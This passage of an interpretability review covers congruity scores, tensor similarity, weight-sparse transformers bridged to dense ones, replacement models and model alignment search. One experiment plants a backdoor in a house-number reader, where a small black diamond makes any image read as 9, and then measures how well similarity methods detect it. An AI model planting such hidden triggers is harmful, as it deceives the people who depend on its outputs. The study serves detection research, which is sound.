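Average congruity was 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This agrees with the earlier circuit studies. Sun and Toneva conclude that Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B are equivalent on this task, and that one could therefore study the smaller model to understand the larger one.

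The two exceptions were Pythia-160M, which had a raised score with GPT-2 medium, and Pythia-410M, which had one with GPT-2 small. Sun and Toneva don't know why, but they suggest that the name-mover heads, which raise the probability of a name from earlier in the sentence, may have subtly similar representations in these models.

A larger problem is that the models in each family also share a general design and training data. The study of 35 image models found that similarity scores can group networks by architecture and training without any information about their algorithms. In this experiment, two models have the same circuit exactly when they belong to the same family, so congruity might reflect family membership rather than a shared algorithm. Separating the two explanations would require models from one family that use different algorithms, or models from different families that use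 the same one.

The family score is ambiguous here too. A score of 0.92 could mean that siblings had no advantage, or that one model's versions were tightly clustered while the other's were spread out. The second explanation is plausible when one model is much larger than the other and has far more heads outside its circuit.

### Predicting punctuation and naming parts of speech

Predicting the next word of ordinary text is too complicated to write as a program, so Sun and Toneva asked whether parts of it resemble a simpler task. They gave GPT-2 prompts like "tree:noun; run:verb; quick:adverb; fluffy:", which it should continue with "adjective". To find the circuit, they shuffled the labels in the prompt and looked for attention heads whose outputs from the original prompt restored the right answer. They selected ten heads in the early and middle layers.

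They then compared this circuit's representations with GPT-2's representations when it predicts the next token in 100 sentences from the web.

| Tokens that GPT-2 predicts | Congruity with naming parts of speech |
|---|---|
| All tokens | 0.48 |
| Articles and prepositions | No significant difference from all tokens |
| Full stops, question marks and exclamation marks | Higher, with a medium effect |
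| Closing brackets and quotation marks | Higher, with a medium effect |
| Punctuation in general, opening brackets and quotation marks | Significant, but with a small effect |

Sun and Toneva had expected this pattern, because ending a sentence depends on its grammar, while choosing an article or preposition also depends on meaning. Their argument is less convincing for closing brackets, because the very simple attention pattern that they note can predict these wouldn't need to identify parts of speech either. Nobody knows the right answer for any of these groups, so the experiment can suggest hypotheses about GPT-2 but can't confirm them.

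Scores are probably comparable only within one experiment. Two very different tasks in one network scored 0.48, higher than the 0.43 among programs that all sort the same list, and much higher than the 0.13 for GPT-2 and Pythia on an identical task.

### What the bounds guarantee

Sun and Toneva also derive bounds on how far apart two interpretations can be. Take all the networks of a given architecture that implement the interpretation $A_1$, and all those that implement $A_2$. For each network in either set, find the nearest network in the other. The largest of these distances is $d_{\text{interp}}$, the distance between the interpretations. The upper bound is

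$$d_{\text{interp}}(A_1,A_2)\le\kappa_1+\kappa_2+2\omega+d_{\text{repr}}+\delta_1+\delta_2+\Delta,$$

and the lower bound is

$$d_{\text{interp}}(A_1,A_2)\ge\frac{d_{\text{repr}}-(\delta_1+\delta_2+\Delta)}{\mathrm{Lip}(\rho_1)+1}.$$

Two interpretations can't be far apart if their implementations vary little and the models' representations are similar, and they can't be close if the representations differ by more than the errors allow.

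| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\kappa_1,\kappa_2$ | The largest distance between two implementations of the same interpretation, or "interpretive compression" |
| $d_{\text{repr}}$ | The distance between the two models' representations |
| $\delta_1,\delta_2$ | The largest error when a linear map predicts a model's output from the representation at any layer, or the reverse |
| $\Delta$ | A limit on the difference between the two models' outputs on the task |
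| $\omega$ | The largest error in recovering the observable components of a circuit from its representation |
| $\mathrm{Lip}(\rho_1)$ | How strongly a change in the first model's circuit can change its representation |

Suppose $\kappa_1=0.2$, $\kappa_2=0.3$, $\omega=0.05$, $\delta_1=\delta_2=0.1$, $\Delta=0.05$ and $d_{\text{repr}}=0.15$. The upper bound is then 1.0. If we describe the algorithms much more abstractly, many more networks count as implementations, and the compression terms $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ might rise to 5 and 6. The upper bound would then be 11.5, and even identical representations would only reduce it to 11.35.

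The most abstract description of permutation detection has a single step, "decide whether the list is a permutation". All six programs implement it, and so does every other network that gives the right answers, so we learn nothing about how two networks work from knowing that they share this description. At the other extreme, only one network implements a description that specifies every weight, and $\kappa$ is 0.

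Sun and Toneva prove that the level of description has to be fixed in advance. Otherwise, any two networks with the same outputs have equivalent interpretations, because both implement the description that goes from input to output in one step. Finding a network that fits both descriptions doesn't help, because one can always build such a network by running the two circuits side by side and averaging their outputs. In the experiments, the choice of components to alter sets the level implicitly.

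The lower bound can never show that two interpretations differ, because its numerator is never positive. In the example, the numerator is 0.15 − 0.25 = −0.10, so the bound guarantees only that the distance is at least some negative number. The same happens with any other values, because one of the paper's lemmas proves that $d_{\text{repr}}$ is at most $\delta_1+\delta_2+\Delta$. The lemma holds because each layer is assumed to be almost a linear function of its model's output, and the two models' outputs are almost the same, so their layers must nearly match. By the same lemma, measuring the similarity can lower the upper bound by at most $\delta_1+\delta_2+\Delta$.

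A third result links these distances to the probability $p$ that a version of the first model is closer to its sibling than to the second model:

$$p\ge1-\min_{\varepsilon>0}\Big(P\big[d_{\text{repr}}^{\text{sibling}}>\kappa_1+\varepsilon\big]+P\big[d_{\text{repr}}^{\text{other}}<d_{\text{interp}}-\varepsilon\big]\Big).$$

The sibling should be closer unless siblings are unusually far apart or the other model's version is unusually close. But the argument holds only if the two interpretations are farther apart than the implementations of $A_1$ are from one another, and the statement omits this condition. If the two interpretations are identical, $d_{\text{interp}}$ is 0 and the formula can give $p\ge1$, even though symmetry limits $p$ to one half. The support for Congruity therefore comes mainly from the experiments.

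### Locating the circuits first

Congruity requires knowing which components lie outside a circuit, but not explaining how the circuit works. Earlier researchers had already identified these components for GPT-2 and Pythia, but Sun and Toneva had to do so themselves for the part-of-speech task. They acknowledge that finding the smallest possible circuit is computationally intractable, but argue that their procedure needs only some components that don't matter, which standard patching methods can find with little compute.

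This makes the search easier, but testing components one at a time can be misleading. If two heads carry copies of the same value, removing either one alone changes nothing, while removing both may destroy the model's ability to do the task. Researchers who alter a whole set of components at once would have to check that the altered model still does the task. Even if it does, it might be relying on a backup component and so no longer implement the original algorithm.

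The score also depends on how much the researchers alter. If they change only a few unimportant heads, the versions stay almost identical, so siblings are nearly always closer to each other than to the other model, and two models with the same algorithm can score close to 0. If they change a great many heads, siblings may be as far from each other as from the other model, which raises the score even when the algorithms differ. Sun and Toneva acknowledge that the choice of changes determines what their procedure compares.

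Congruity's main limitation for transferring a finding is that it alters only the components that shouldn't matter. It never changes a value that the algorithm uses, so it doesn't test whether the second model would respond to such a change as the first one would. A high score between a small, well-understood model and a large one is a reason to expect the same circuit in the large model, but to confirm it, researchers would still have to swap the circuit's values there and check the outputs. The score also doesn't identify which algorithm the models share, and several programs may fit the same circuit, as Méloux and colleagues showed.

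### Comparing weights instead of activations

Congruity depends on the inputs that researchers choose, so it can miss a mechanism that those inputs never trigger. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with tensor similarity, a measure calculated from the networks' weights. It needs no data or circuits, but it applies only to networks that compute polynomials.

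The basic building block is a bilinear layer, which multiplies two linear functions of its input:

$$f(x)=D\big((Lx)\odot(Rx)\big).$$

Here $L$, $R$ and $D$ are weight matrices and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Two such layers can have different weights and still compute the same function. For example, with $L=(1,0)$, $R=(0,1)$ and $D=1$, the output is $x_1x_2$. Swapping $L$ and $R$ leaves the output unchanged, but the cosine similarity between the two sets of weights is only 0.33.

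Tensor similarity removes this problem by averaging over the order of the factors. In the version that Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues prefer, the result for a single layer equals

$$\mathrm{sim}(f,g)=\frac{\mathbb E[f(x)\cdot g(x)]}{\sqrt{\mathbb E\lVert f(x)\rVert^2\;\mathbb E\lVert g(x)\rVert^2}},$$

where the averages run over all inputs from a standard normal distribution. Because the functions are polynomials, there is an exact formula for these averages, so nobody has to sample any inputs. The similarity is 1 exactly when one function is a positive multiple of the other, and it is 1 for the two layers above.

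This guarantee covers the outputs for every possible input, so it is much stronger than agreement on test data, but it does not cover intermediate values. Two programs that recognise permutations in different ways would count as identical by this standard if they gave the same answer on every input.

The exact calculation takes too much computation for networks with several layers, so Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues work layer by layer and ignore the order of factors only within each layer. Suppose one network computes $x_1x_2$ and $x_3x_4$ in its first layer and multiplies the results in its second, while another computes $x_1x_3$ and $x_2x_4$ first. Their outputs are always the same, but the layer-by-layer calculation gives a similarity of 0. A score of 1 still proves that two deep networks compute the same function up to scale, but a low score doesn't prove that they compute different ones.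 The low score in this example reflects a real difference in intermediate values, but the measure isn't guaranteed to find such differences in general.

Looking at every input is most useful for detecting a hidden mechanism. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a network to read house numbers, then trained it further with a backdoor to read any image with a small black diamond as a 9. The backdoor worked 96% of the time, and accuracy on clean test images was 81%. To measure how well each method detected the change, they grouped the networks into those from before the backdoor and those from after it, then took the average similarity within each group and subtracted the average similarity between the groups.

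| What they compared | Gap between the groups |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Weights, entry by entry | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity for the output "9" only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

Comparing outputs on the altered images worked best, but it required knowing about the diamond beforehand. Tensor similarity detected the change without this knowledge. When applied to each output separately, it also showed which answer the backdoor affected.

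They also followed a bilinear network as it learned addition modulo 113. Tensor similarity between saved copies of the network showed that it kept reorganising after its accuracy on new pairs had jumped to 100%, and that its frequencies settled only near the end of training. In a two-layer language model with 2.9 million parameters, the measure showed distinct stages of training that other measures did not separate clearly. These experiments mostly compare a network with earlier or later copies of itself, and none compares two networks that solve a task by different known algorithms, as the permutation test did.

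Averaging over normally distributed inputs can also give weight to parts of a network that real inputs never use. In a test of small networks on nine kinds of input, the correlation between tensor similarity and the similarity of actual outputs was above 0.9 for eight kinds. For the ninth, where one of the four input numbers was always −10, the correlation was 0.61. That number was never the correct answer, so many of the network's weights had no effect on the result.

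The method covers bilinear layers and a form of attention that multiplies two linear attention patterns instead of using softmax. It also covers transformers that combine these with a residual stream. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues cite evidence that such transformers perform about as well as standard ones, but they acknowledge that their method excludes most state-of-the-art architectures. It also excludes GPT-2, Pythia and the transformers that Tracr compiles, all of which use softmax attention.

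## A sparse transformer coupled to a dense one

Compiled transformers are readable because someone wrote the program first, but nobody can write a program that predicts ordinary text or code as well as a trained network does. Another way to get a readable model is to let a network learn its own algorithm with so few connections that people can trace them. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried this at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. Their known model is a transformer whose weights are almost all zero. They understand how it does certain tasks, but not the model as a whole. Their opaque model is an ordinary dense transformer, whose weights are almost all nonzero.

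The researchers transferred findings in two ways. First, they used a circuit from a sparse model to predict a mistake and looked for the same mistake in dense models. Second, they trained a sparse model to match a particular dense model, changed a value in the sparse model, and translated that change into the dense model's activations.

### Training with almost all weights at zero

Dense networks may be hard to interpret because of superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so each neuron helps represent many concepts. Some connections between neurons are only side effects of this sharing, and researchers call them interference weights. Leo Gao argues in *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that forcing weights to zero is a straightforward way to ensure that no interference weights remain.

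The sparse models resemble GPT-2 and learned to predict the next token of Python code. Most have eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 channels. After every training step, Gao and colleagues kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero. Over the first half of training, they gradually reduced the share they kept, until about 1 in 1,000 weights remained in the sparsest models. A zeroed weight still receives updates, so it can become nonzero again if it grows large enough. They also limited nonzero activations, usually to about one in four.

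Even a sparse model does many things at once, so they pruned it to find the circuit for each task. They wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations, such as a single or a double quotation mark. A node in a circuit is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to one channel of the residual stream. Each node gets a switch, and switching it off fixes the node at its average value over the training data. An optimiser then chooses the switches that minimise

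$$\mathcal L=\mathrm{CE}_{\text{task}}+\lambda k,$$

where $k$ is the number of nodes left on and $\lambda$ sets the price of a node. Gao and colleagues looked for the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

At equal task loss, the circuits in a sparse model had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. In a further check, switching off only the circuit's nodes made the model much worse at the task.

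### Closing a quotation mark

In the simplest task, the model must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit works in two steps.

1. The first MLP turns the opening quotation mark into two values. One is positive for both kinds of mark, so it detects a quotation mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it records the type.
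2. A later attention head uses the detector as its key and the type as its value. Its query is roughly constant. At the last token, the head therefore attends to the opening mark and copies its type.

Suppose the key is 5 at the opening mark and 0 at nine other tokens, and the query is 1. The softmax then gives the opening mark a share of $e^5/(e^5+9)$, or about 0.94. If the type is 1 for a double mark, −1 for a single one and 0 elsewhere, the head writes 0.94 or −0.94, and the sign determines the closing mark.

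The circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections. Its four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, almost a quarter of which belong to this circuit. Gao and colleagues hope someone could find such a circuit by following the connections, without knowing the task in advance. They also tested the claim that the query is constant. Fixing it at one value across all the training text raised the model's loss less than a fifth as much as removing it did.

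### Predicting a mistake from the bracket circuit

A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is nested inside another. Its first attention head attends evenly to all earlier tokens and averages a signal that marks opening brackets, which gives a measure of depth. A second head compares this measure with a threshold and makes the model output two closing brackets if the depth is high enough.

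This circuit is less tidy. Its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the description leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, which have another 1,217 connections. Gao and colleagues also rescaled two nodes by hand so they could remove parts that seemed redundant.

Averaging is a poor way to count, because the result depends on the length of the text. Suppose the threshold is 0.15.

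| Text so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Closing brackets predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | One, which is right |
| A nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Two, which is right |
| A flat list after a comment with a stray opening bracket | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | Two, which is wrong |
| A long nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | One, which is wrong |

Gao and colleagues produced both mistakes in the sparse model. The second, which they call context dilution, also occurred in the model before pruning, and it varied with the strength of the depth channel as lists grew longer. The result before pruning matters because a simplified model can generalise differently from its original, as Friedman and colleagues found with nested brackets.

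Dense models of similar capability also made mistakes on long lists. This is a success for the analysis of the sparse circuit, because the model's accuracy alone would not have led anyone to look for this error. But Gao and colleagues compared only the outputs of the dense models. They did not look for a depth signal inside them or change one. A dense model might fail on long lists for other reasons, such as having seen few of them in training. Gao and colleagues conclude only that the weakness is not peculiar to sparse models.

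A sharper test could use the same circuit. If a dense model also averages, adding stray brackets should correct its mistake on long lists. In the example, a comment with two stray brackets would raise the long nested list's average to 4/22, or 0.18, back above the threshold. There is no obvious reason for stray brackets to help a model that fails on long lists because of something other than averaging.

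Tokens that are hard for a sparse model also tend to be hard for a dense one, and the correlation is comparable to that between two dense models trained from different random starts. This is another sign that sparse and dense models behave alike, but like the mistake on long lists, it is evidence only about their outputs.

### Bridges between the two models

To study a particular dense model, Gao and colleagues trained a new sparse model alongside a set of bridges, one before each attention layer and each MLP. Each bridge's encoder translates the dense model's activations into sparse ones, using a linear map followed by a step that keeps only the largest values. Its decoder is a linear map in the other direction. The dense model is already trained, so only the sparse model and the bridges have to change.

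Let $h_i^d$ and $h_i^s$ be the dense and sparse activations at location $i$, with encoder $f_i$ and decoder $g_i$. The first training term measures how accurately the bridge reconstructs each model's activations from the other's:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{rec}}=\sum_i \mathrm{NMSE}\big(f_i(h_i^d),h_i^s\big)+\mathrm{NMSE}\big(g_i(h_i^s),h_i^d\big).$$

NMSE is the squared error divided by the overall size of the activations. A low NMSE is not enough, because a small error can fall on a direction that strongly affects the output, as with the hard feature in Lampinen and colleagues' network.

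Gao and colleagues therefore also ran the two models in combination. They started in the dense model, crossed a bridge at location $i$ and finished in the sparse model, or the reverse. If $S_{\ge i}$ and $D_{\ge i}$ are the remaining parts of the sparse and dense models, the two terms are

$$\mathcal L_{d\to s}=\sum_i\mathrm{KL}\big(y^d,\,S_{\ge i}(f_i(h_i^d))\big),\qquad \mathcal L_{s\to d}=\sum_i\mathrm{KL}\big(y^d,\,D_{\ge i}(g_i(h_i^s))\big).$$

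Here $y^d$ is the dense model's own prediction, and KL measures how far another prediction is from it. The sparse model also keeps learning to predict code.

This is close to model stitching in both directions, except that the researchers also train one of the networks. Ideally, they would have trained on every mixture of sparse and dense layers, but the four-layer models in this experiment have eight attention and MLP blocks, which gives 256 mixtures. They therefore used only runs that switch between the models once.

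### Carrying an edit into the dense model

The edit starts from one channel of the sparse model. Gao and colleagues chose this channel by hand from the task's circuit because it was important for the task and seemed to encode a recognisable feature.

1. Run the sparse model on a prompt with a double quotation mark and on the same prompt with a single one.
2. Subtract the channel's activation in the first run from its activation in the second, at every token.
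3. Multiply each difference by the decoder's row for that channel. This gives a vector with as many entries as the dense model's activations.
4. Rescale the vectors to allow for the different typical size of activations in the two models, and add them to the dense model's activations on the double-quote prompt.

In symbols, the change at token $t$ is

$$h_t^d\leftarrow h_t^d+\alpha\rho\,\big(a_t^{\text{single}}-a_t^{\text{double}}\big)\,g_c,$$

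where $a_t$ is the channel's activation, $g_c$ is its row in the decoder and $\rho$ is the rescaling. The steering strength $\alpha$ runs from 0, for no change, to 1, for the full difference. Suppose the channel is at 1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, $g_c$ is (0.5, 0, −0.1), and no rescaling is necessary. At full strength, the dense activation at the quotation mark changes by (−1, 0, 0.2). At half strength, it changes by half as much.

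Gao and colleagues reported two such edits, on two different sparse models bridged to the same dense one.

| | Quotation marks | Colons |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt for the dense model | A string that opens with a double mark | Code that ends in `return True` |
| What the sparse channel encodes | The type of mark | Whether the line begins with "if", "while" or "except" |
| Where they made the edit | Input to the last attention layer | Input to the last MLP |
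| Direction of the edit | Towards a single mark | Towards `while True`, which needs a colon |
| Effect in the dense model | The probability of a single mark rose steeply | The probability of a colon rose, but less steeply |

The predicted effects appeared inside the opaque network, but their size is hard to judge. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* plots them as curves on logarithmic axes, which span probabilities from about 1% to 100% for the single mark and from 0.01% to 100% for the colon. A colon could therefore become many times more likely and still be improbable. Gao and colleagues describe the editing as "at least partially successful" in both cases.

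The paper also reports few controls. The figure has reference lines for "no steering" and "random", but the paper doesn't define "random", which could mean a random edit or the level of guessing. The appendix describes how the researchers scaled the edit but reports no edits to unrelated channels. Copying the dense model's real activation from the other prompt, as Kantamneni and Tegmark did for GPT-J, would also have helped show how large the effect could be.

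### From two edits to a shared mechanism

Joint training limits what a match between the two models can show. If two separately trained networks matched, we might learn something about how networks solve the task in general. These two were trained to match, so the sparse model is more like a custom-made explanation of the dense one, and we still have to check whether that explanation is right.

The edits go beyond the training, which used activations from complete, unedited runs and never changed one channel on its own, but they may not go far beyond it. The two prompts differ only in the type of quotation mark. If the decoder reconstructs dense activations well, adding the translated difference between the two sparse runs would almost turn one dense run into the other, much as in Soulos and colleagues' edits to SCAN commands. Beyond that, the edit shows that a single sparse channel carries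 enough of the difference to change the answer.

This supports the claim that the dense model's last attention layer uses information about the type of quotation mark, roughly along the direction that the bridge supplies. It doesn't establish the whole circuit, which also has a detector that directs attention to the opening mark. If the dense model works the same way, weakening the detector should shift its attention away from the mark, and changing the type should then have little effect. Gao and colleagues did not report this kind of edit, or any edit to the bracket circuit through a bridge. In the colon task, they edited the input to the last MLP, so the result provides little evidence about earlier steps.

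Steering can succeed even when nobody understands either model. Oozeer and colleagues translated steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour, between language models and reported 96% transfer. This could be very useful for controlling a model, but it doesn't explain how either model works.

An edit can transfer perfectly between two networks that use different algorithms. For example, Morrison and colleagues tried to tell apart two ways of computing $2x+2$. The first network stores $h=2x$ and outputs $h+2$, and the second stores $h'=x+1$ and outputs $2h'$. The map $h'=h/2+1$ translates every hidden value of the first network into the corresponding value of the second. Adding 4 to $h$ raises the first network's output by 4. The map turns this edit into an increase of 2 in $h'$, which also raises the second network's output by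 4. Every such edit has the predicted effect.

### Checking the sparse circuits themselves

The transfer also depends on having understood the sparse model correctly. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the sparse training on simple English stories and found that pruning can give a misleading picture of the model. Sparse models again tended to have smaller circuits than a dense one, although on one of three tasks only two sparse models had smaller circuits, and the reduction was smaller.

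In one test, Drori used a nonsense task. In the ordinary task, the model continues a sentence about a man with "he" and a sentence about a woman with "she". Drori changed the correct answers to "is" for men and "when" for women. The pruning method still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate. The ordinary task needed about ten nodes, so the method did distinguish the two, but it should not have found a small, accurate circuit for something the model had never learned.

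Selective deletion can create such behaviour. Suppose three nodes add 2, −3 and 1 to the score for "is" when the name is male, and −2, 3 and −1 when it is female. The full model's score is 0 either way, so it has no preference. If we delete the second node, the scores become 3 and −3, and the remaining circuit appears to use the name's gender to predict "is".

Other tests compared the pruned circuit with the original model more directly. In one case, an attention head attended mainly to the name in the original model but spread its attention evenly in the pruned model. The circuit still worked because it had kept only value channels that respond to names. In another case, a node that was active on male names in the original model was active on female names after pruning.

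The pruned circuits could also generalise differently from the original model. In prompts like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", the right continuation is "him". Drori pruned with prompts in which the two people always had opposite genders. A circuit can solve these by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. Only the first method works when both people have the same gender. The original model was right on 81% of same-gender prompts, so it could not have relied on the second method alone. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the required loss, and many of those circuits gave the right answer a probability close to zero on same-gender prompts.

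Normalisation may contribute to the problem. A transformer rescales its activations before producing an output, and pruning makes the activations smaller, so the rescaling amplifies whatever the circuit still writes. When Drori held the scale at its value in the original model, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss. Holding the scale fixed improved generalisation in the larger of two models but worsened it in the smaller one.

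These findings count against the pruning method, not sparse training, as Drori acknowledges. Drori mostly set deleted nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average values. Using averages gave larger circuits, with about 100 nodes for the pronoun task, which Drori suspects may have been more faithful. One suggestion in the comments on the post is to delete random or deliberately difficult subsets of the supposedly irrelevant nodes, so that an optimiser can't rely on one convenient combination.

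Gao and colleagues had conceded that their circuits fall short of causal scrubbing, a stricter test in which researchers should be able to replace an irrelevant node's value with any value it takes on other inputs, and to swap two values that the explanation treats as equivalent. But their best evidence goes beyond pruning. They confirmed the roles of nodes in the circuits they interpreted by changing activations by hand, and the unpruned model made the mistakes they had predicted from the bracket circuit. An edit across a bridge is also partly independent of this problem, because pruning suggested which channel to change but the change was tested on the dense model.

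### How much of a sparse model is readable

Task circuits cover a small part of a network. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) instead took individual nonzero weights from the MLPs and asked whether a short description could capture when each one matters.

The researchers set a weight to zero, found the tokens where this changed the model's predictions most, and had a language model write candidate rules for those tokens. For one weight, the rule was that the current token is "import" or "from". To score a rule, they removed the weight everywhere and then restored it only where the rule applied, which had to undo at least 75% of the damage. Restoring it only where the rule did not apply could undo at most 25%. The rule also could apply to at most half of all tokens. For the "import" rule, restoring the weight where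 the rule applied undid 100% of the damage, and restoring it elsewhere undid 0%.

| Model | Weights that passed on one new sample of text | Weights that passed reliably on ten new samples |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, also dense | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Drori's two models make the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and differ in whether training forced weights to zero. The comparison shows that sparsity makes weights easier to describe, but no bridge connects the models, so it doesn't transfer a finding from one to the other. Drori's published code can train bridges, but the post reports no edits made through one.

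Even in the best model, most nonzero weights lack a reliable description of this kind, partly because the rules use only nearby tokens and can't express, for instance, whether a string is still open. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also stress that a rule explains when a weight matters, not what it computes. A sparse transformer is therefore a known model only for the tasks that someone has analyzed.

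Results may also depend on how sparse the model is. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) examines how the level of sparsity affects claims about circuits, using three models trained from different random starts at each of several levels.

### Replacement models

Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (2025) takes a different approach to building a readable counterpart. It replaces the MLPs in an 18-layer language model with more interpretable components called cross-layer transcoders, forming a "replacement model". A transcoder takes the activations that enter an MLP and learns to reproduce the MLP's output with a small number of active features. In the cross-layer version, a feature can also contribute to the outputs of later MLPs. Researchers then trace how features influence one another on a particular prompt and draw the result as an attribution graph.

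The replacement model fits the opaque model much more closely than a bridged sparse transformer does, because it shares the opaque model's remaining parts. Edits are also easier to translate, because each feature has an output vector in the opaque model's activation space. Researchers can add or subtract that vector in the opaque model without a separate bridge, then check whether later features and the answer change as the graph predicts.

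Gao and colleagues point out that the graphs don't fully explain why attention heads attend where they do, and that the connections between features are noisy enough that researchers have to trace each prompt separately. The graphs may also partly reflect the features that the transcoder happened to learn. A sparse transformer partly avoids this problem because its circuits consist of weights that the model uses, but the problem returns when the aim is to explain a separate dense model.

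In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) uses the term "mechanistic faithfulness" for the question of whether a sparse replacement works the same way as the component it replaces. He compares this to sorting, where many different algorithms can produce the same result.

A simple example is an MLP that computes the absolute value of a number by adding $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. If the only training inputs are −2 and 3, a replacement could have one feature that activates on −2 and outputs 2, and another that activates on 3 and outputs 3. It would reproduce every training output with one active feature at a time, but it would be a lookup table that doesn't cover other inputs, such as 5.

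*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports a related failure in a small model that computes with true and false values by a known mechanism. The transcoders matched the model's behaviour but represented its multi-step calculations as sums of one-step calculations.

Suppose a model first computes "$a$ and $b$" and then combines the result with $c$ to get "$a$ and $b$ and $c$". A cross-layer transcoder could replace both steps with one feature that detects all three inputs directly and writes to the later layer. This replacement would give the same answer as the model on all eight possible inputs, and a penalty on active features can favour it because it needs fewer of them. But if all three inputs are true and we overwrite "$a$ and $b$" with "false", the original model's answer becomes "false", while the replacement has no such step to overwrite. An experimenter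 who worked only from the replacement's graph would not think to try this edit.

Testing a replacement on unfamiliar inputs would help expose a lookup table, but it can't show in general that the replacement uses the same mechanism as the original. In a LessWrong discussion of the transcoder result, one participant notes that two models could multiply any two numbers perfectly in different ways. Edits are better evidence when they target an intermediate step where the two mechanisms differ.

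Drori expects attribution graphs to be more faithful than the pruned circuits, because the method for simplifying them doesn't directly optimise the model's loss, but had not tested this. Researchers may also be able to avoid using a replacement. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues report that a dense model's computation can be described as sparsely with its own MLP neurons as with sparse autoencoder features, and they trace circuits through those neurons. If that holds widely, researchers would have less reason to accept the risk that a second model works differently.

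### The cost of sparse training

Sparse transformers need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable capability. One reason is that graphics processors are built to multiply large, regular blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights don't form such blocks. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the units for dense multiplication perform about 989 trillion operations per second, and the rest of the chip about 60 trillion. Gao and colleagues think that better software could narrow the gap but that sparse models will never be as efficient as dense ones. They also found it hard to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

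They therefore don't expect anyone to build a sparse copy of a frontier model. One of their proposals is to train a series of sparse models up to the level of GPT-3 and use their circuits as a guide to what to look for in larger dense models. This proposal depends on the universality hypothesis, and the results on modular addition are a reason to be cautious about it.

The other proposal is to bridge a sparse model to a frontier model on a narrow range of inputs, such as those involving deception or refusal. That would save computation, but a narrow range also makes it easier for the sparse model to give the same outputs through a different mechanism. To rule this out, researchers would have to edit several steps of the proposed circuit inside the frontier model, including steps where the edit would have a different effect if the frontier model used a rival mechanism.

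## Opaque networks that can be observed but not edited

Editing several steps of a circuit inside a frontier model requires access that researchers often lack. Researchers who can only record activations can use a known model to predict the effect of an edit, but they can't check the prediction. Those who can see only outputs can't compare activations either.

Grant proposes a method for networks whose activations can be read but not edited. It is a variant of Model Alignment Search (MAS), which in its basic form requires full access to both networks.

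### One rotation for each network

MAS extends distributed alignment search, the method that located the price-check variables in Alpaca, from one network to several. Each network $i$ gets its own matrix $Q_i$, which is a rotation or reflection times a scale factor. Training tries to give the same few rotated coordinates the same meaning in every network, so that researchers can copy them from one network to another. For two networks of equal width, the swap is

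$$h_i'=Q_i^{-1}\big((I-D)\,Q_ih_i+D\,Q_jh_j\big).$$

Here $h_i$ is the hidden vector of the network that receives the edit, and $h_j$ is the hidden vector of the network that supplies the new value, usually computed on a different input. $D$ keeps the shared coordinates and sets the others to zero. This is the swap from distributed alignment search, except that the new value can come from another network.

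Suppose network 1 stores a count along the direction (0.6, 0.8) and network 2 stores it along (0, 1). At a count of 5, network 1's hidden vector is (3, 4). Network 2 is at a count of 2 and also holds an unrelated value, 7, so its hidden vector is (7, 2). Rotating each vector to put the count first gives (5, 0) and (2, 7). Copying network 1's count into network 2 gives (5, 7), which becomes (7, 5) when we rotate back. Network 2 should now behave as if it had counted to 5, with the unrelated value unchanged.

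Training uses swaps in both directions between the networks. It also uses swaps within each network, where $i=j$, because these push the shared coordinates towards directions that affect that network's own output. Grant then tests new swaps in every direction, including within each network, and reports the IIA of the worst swap direction.

### Passing a count between networks

Most of Grant's experiments use a counting task, in which a network reads 1 to 20 items followed by a trigger, then has to produce the same number of responses and end the sequence. Grant trained two-layer transformers and gated recurrent units (GRUs), a common type of recurrent network, to more than 99.99% accuracy.

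A program for this task needs only one number, which goes up by one with each item and down by one with each response. Distributed alignment search matched this number to directions in the GRUs, so a GRU can serve as the known model for another network. When Grant swapped hidden states between GRUs trained from different random starts, the second GRU produced the number of responses given by the first one's count. This supports the claim that a rotation can map one network's stored count to the other's.

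Stitching also passes activations from one network to another, but it is an easier test. For the GRUs, which have 128 hidden neurons, four shared coordinates were enough to transfer the behaviour under MAS, whereas stitching was almost perfect with a rank-2 map, which passes on only two numbers.

One reason is that stitching replaces the receiving network's entire hidden vector, so the map only has to produce one vector that works for each count. A MAS swap leaves part of the old vector in place, so the copied coordinates have to override the old count whatever else the vector contains.

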